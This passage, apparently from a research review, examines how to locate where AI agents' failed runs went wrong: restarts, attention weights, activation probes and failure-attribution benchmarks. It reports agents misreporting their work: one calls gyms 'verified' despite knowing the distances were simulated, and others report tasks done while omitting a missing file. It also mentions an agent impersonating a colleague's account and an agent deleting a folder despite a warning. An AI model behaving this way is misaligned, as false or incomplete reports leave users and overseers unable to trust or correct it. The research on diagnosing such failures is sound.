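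Du and colleagues used this method on mathematics problems. They also tried it on 100 questions about whether someone was in the wrong in a dispute, with and without a hint that the person wasn't. They called a step consequential if it lastingly changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Such a step appeared in 58% of the responses without the hint and 15% of those with it. The hint seems to have settled most answers before the model wrote anything. The experiment used one small model, but it suggests that some of an agent's mistakes won't have a step at which they arose.

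A step can also matter without being consequential in this sense. If the model writes an equivalent step every time the researchers restart it, the step leaves the probability unchanged even though the answer depends on it. The researchers would have to delete or contradict the step to detect that dependence.

Restarts should begin well before the visible failure. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues sampled, they estimate that the error arose a median of 18% of the way through, and the symptom typically appeared after another two thirds of the run. In one run they describe, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A researcher who restarted the agent during the wait would find that it nearly always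 failed, but would not learn why.

### Attention weights as a substitute for gaze

A log shows only that the warning was available to the model. A fixation is stronger evidence of attention, because a person can look at only one place at a time and so chose to look at the warning, however briefly, instead of anything else in view.

Attention weights look like a substitute for the missing eye-tracking record. Most language models contain many attention heads, components that pass information between positions in the text. For each new piece of text, a head gives every earlier position a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A large weight on the warning resembles a long dwell time.

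The resemblance between attention weights and a person's gaze is misleading. A model can have hundreds of attention heads, and they spread their weight differently, so the weights don't identify a single focus for the whole model. By the later layers, the information stored at one word's position has mixed with information from other words. A head's output may also have no effect on the rest of the model.

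Researchers have argued since at least 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. That year, Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*. In models that classified text, they found that attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of which words mattered. They could also often substitute very different weights without much changing the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*, arguing that the original weights aren't meaningless just because other weights also work. Both papers studied small models with far simpler attention than current ones, so they give reason for caution but don't measure how misleading attention is today.

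Newer results suggest that some attention heads carry useful information that the model may not use. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave seven small models transcripts of failed runs from Who&When and asked which step had caused the failure. Using transcripts with known answers, they selected up to five heads per model that put most weight on the correct step just before the model answered. They then pushed the model's output towards the step these heads weighted most heavily.

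For all seven models, this intervention identified the exact step more often than the best ordinary prompt did, on both short and long runs. For the smallest model, accuracy on short runs rose from 24% to 38%. The chosen heads therefore held information that the models didn't use in their ordinary answers.

That is useful for anyone who wants better answers from the model, but it is evidence against treating attention as gaze. A head could give the most attention to the right step while the model's output named a different one, much as a radiologist can look at a nodule and not report it. The researchers also needed labelled examples to find the right heads. Without them, someone studying the deleted folder could probably find one head that gave the warning a lot of attention and another that gave it almost none.

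### Probes of internal activations

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Researchers can use it to test whether those numbers contain a piece of information that doesn't appear in the model's answer.

Zheng and colleagues recorded the activations at the end of each step in a transcript. They trained a probe on them to distinguish the steps that people had labelled as the cause of failure from all the others, then used it to identify the step most likely to have caused the failure in new transcripts.

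| Exact step identified, across seven models | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary prompt | 11–24% | 4–18% |
| Probe | 37–48% | 18–29% |

Zheng and colleagues' name for the difference, a "knows-but-won't-say gap", is too strong because the probe was trained on labelled failures and the prompted models were not. The probe could have picked up regularities in the labels, for example that the failing step tends to come early or from a particular agent. Training a classifier on only each step's position and the agent that produced it would show how much of the gap such regularities explain.

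Validating a probe takes three kinds of test. First, the researcher has to measure its accuracy on examples that were not used to train it or to choose which layer to read. Second, the probe has to beat simple alternatives, such as predicting from the step's position alone, and a probe trained on shuffled labels. Third, the researcher changes the activations along the direction the probe identified and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Without this last test, the researcher can't tell whether the model uses the information the probe found or only stores it.

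A probe could help with agent D, whose answers and actions disagree. Researchers could train it on other tasks to recognise when the context says that no second copy exists, then apply it just before the deletion, without asking the agent anything. If the probe detected this information, it would be less likely that the agent had missed the warning entirely. Researchers could then strengthen that signal and rerun the task to see whether the agent deleted less often. If the probe detected nothing, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model may hold the information in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

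### Benchmarks for finding the failed step

Several benchmarks test whether people or models can find where an agent's run went wrong. Who&When, published in 2025, is the most widely used. Its labels identify the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the step whose correction would have prevented the failure.

Models have become better at finding this step but are still unreliable. *AgenTracer*, which introduced a small model trained for the task, reported that the accuracy of leading reasoning models was generally below 10%. Zheng and colleagues found that five newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic named the exact step in 43–52% of short runs and 25–39% of long ones. Their percentages imply only 28 long runs, so the best result is 11 out of 28, with a 95% Wilson interval from about 24% to 58%. The differences between the five models are therefore weak evidence that one is better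 than another.

Coming within a few steps is much more common than finding the exact step. *DeFA* (2026) reports that a method in which a model judges the steps one at a time found the exact step in 22–27% of the Who&When runs and came within three steps in about 60%. Three steps is a wide margin here, because most of these runs are short, with an average of about nine steps. In a nine-step run, always guessing the fifth step would come within three steps of every step except the first and the last.

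Locating the failed stage is difficult partly because experts disagree about which steps caused the failure. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently marked every step they thought helped cause the failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. These figures imply that when one expert marked a step, any other expert had about a 48% chance of having marked it too.

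Many failures have several reasonable explanations, In and colleagues argue. For example, one expert may expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts an attempt to solve the problem with code. They conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer. This is partly right, but the experts may also have disagreed because their instructions deliberately gave no guidance on what should count. They might agree more if they first settled on a critical cue and a correct response.

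*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) records the type of each error as well as its location. Four annotators labeled 841 errors in 148 runs, using more than 20 categories, including misinterpreting a tool's output, choosing the wrong tool and losing track of earlier context. The best model then available matched the annotators on both location and category only 11% of the time. Nearly every model completely failed to identify lost context, the category closest to failing to retain a cue.

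Deshpande and colleagues report high agreement between annotators, because reviewers changed only 5–6% of the spans (single model or tool calls) that they checked. But the reviewers were checking existing labels, which tends to produce more agreement than labelling from scratch. Only about 29% of spans in the dataset contained an error, so if all the changes were to those spans, reviewers would have changed almost a fifth of them.

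Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, got much better results on TRAIL by having a model judge each span separately. Their system matched location and category for 62% of the errors it reported in research tasks and 64% in programming tasks. When the same underlying model read each run in one go, the figures were 15% and 1%. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which built the system. These percentages cover only the errors that a system reports, so a system that flags a few obvious errors and misses the rest could score well. On a measure that penalises missed error types, the system still did better, but by less (0.55 against 0.43 for research tasks, and 0.70 against 0.50 for programming).

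*Who&When Pro*, a 2026 successor to Who&When, avoids the disagreement between experts by creating the failures. It replays the start of a successful run exactly, injects an error, and continues the run. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps only the cases in which the injected error turns success into failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. As with planted cues in a flight simulator, the weakness is that injected errors may not resemble the ones agents make on their own.

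*Fine-MFA* (2026) uses 270 real failures by agents that control a simulated body or a computer screen. Models helped review the annotations, and people resolved the discrepancies. Most of the errors began in reasoning or action. In 145 of the runs, identifying the failure depended on visual information as well as text, so a written trace alone would not have been enough.

| Benchmark | What it labels | How close this is to a stage |
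|---|---|---|
| Who&When | The responsible agent and one decisive step | A position in the run, with no stage |
| In and colleagues' benchmark | Every step that an expert blames, with reasons | A position and a written cause |
| TRAIL | The location and type of each error | Some types resemble stages, such as misinterpreting output |
| *Who&When Pro* | Agent, step and one of 18 error modes | Modes fall into groups such as perception, reasoning and action |
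| *Fine-MFA* | The source of the error and its mechanism | The closest, with sources such as reasoning and action |

None of these benchmarks is built around a critical cue, so they can't be used directly to distinguish a warning the agent never registered from one it discounted. "Reasoning" could cover both a misread warning and a discounted one.

### Risks stated but not acted on

Wang and colleagues come closest to following a cue through a run. They had a language model read 95 failed runs, mostly from Who&When, and look for evidence that contradicted the agent's error and appeared before the failure became visible. It found such evidence in 68 of them.

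| What happened to the contradicting evidence | Runs |
|---|---|
| An agent acted on it | 7 |
| An agent acknowledged it but carried on unchanged | 19 |
| It was in an agent's input, but no agent mentioned it | 41 |

In the remaining run, presumably no agent received the evidence. In one of the 19 acknowledged cases, an agent assigned to check some gyms noted that their distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

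In those 19 runs, the agent stated a problem and then proceeded. They aren't all cases of discounting, because an agent can repeat a fact without working out what follows from it. The agent checking the gyms may not have realised that simulated distances made its verification worthless. An analyst could count a case as discounting only if the agent also stated the consequence. The 41 cases in which the agent didn't mention the problem are even harder to assign to a stage.

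The annotator also classified how each error began. It attributed 42% of errors to a wrong decision despite adequate information, 26% to inventing a fact or result, and 11% to misreading or dropping an observation. The 11% may be an undercount, because "adequate information" means only that the agent had received what it needed. An agent that never registered a warning could be put in the same category as one that discounted it.

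Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured agreement with human annotators, and they expect a human check to change some of these classifications. They also studied only failed runs. Successful agents may fail to mention just as much contradicting evidence, so the 41 cases don't show that ignoring the evidence caused the failures.

In 29 of the 95 runs, an agent or tool flagged that something had gone wrong, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent made a new plan but kept the mistaken belief behind the old one, so it soon got stuck again. If the belief came from a misread warning, telling the agent to try another action doesn't correct the misreading.

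Agents can also leave a problem out of their final report. For example, an agent might fail to find a file it needs, finish the task without it, and tell the user that everything is done.

This kind of omission is a failure to report, and the agent may have handled the obstacle correctly at every earlier stage. Researchers could rerun the task with an instruction to list every obstacle. If the agent then mentions the missing file, it may have noticed the problem the first time too, although the instruction could also have made it check its work more carefully. Asking the agent afterwards whether a file was missing wouldn't show whether it noticed during the run, because the error message may still be in its context. Its actions after the error are better evidence. If it searched for the file under another name or created a substitute, it had noticed that the file was missing.
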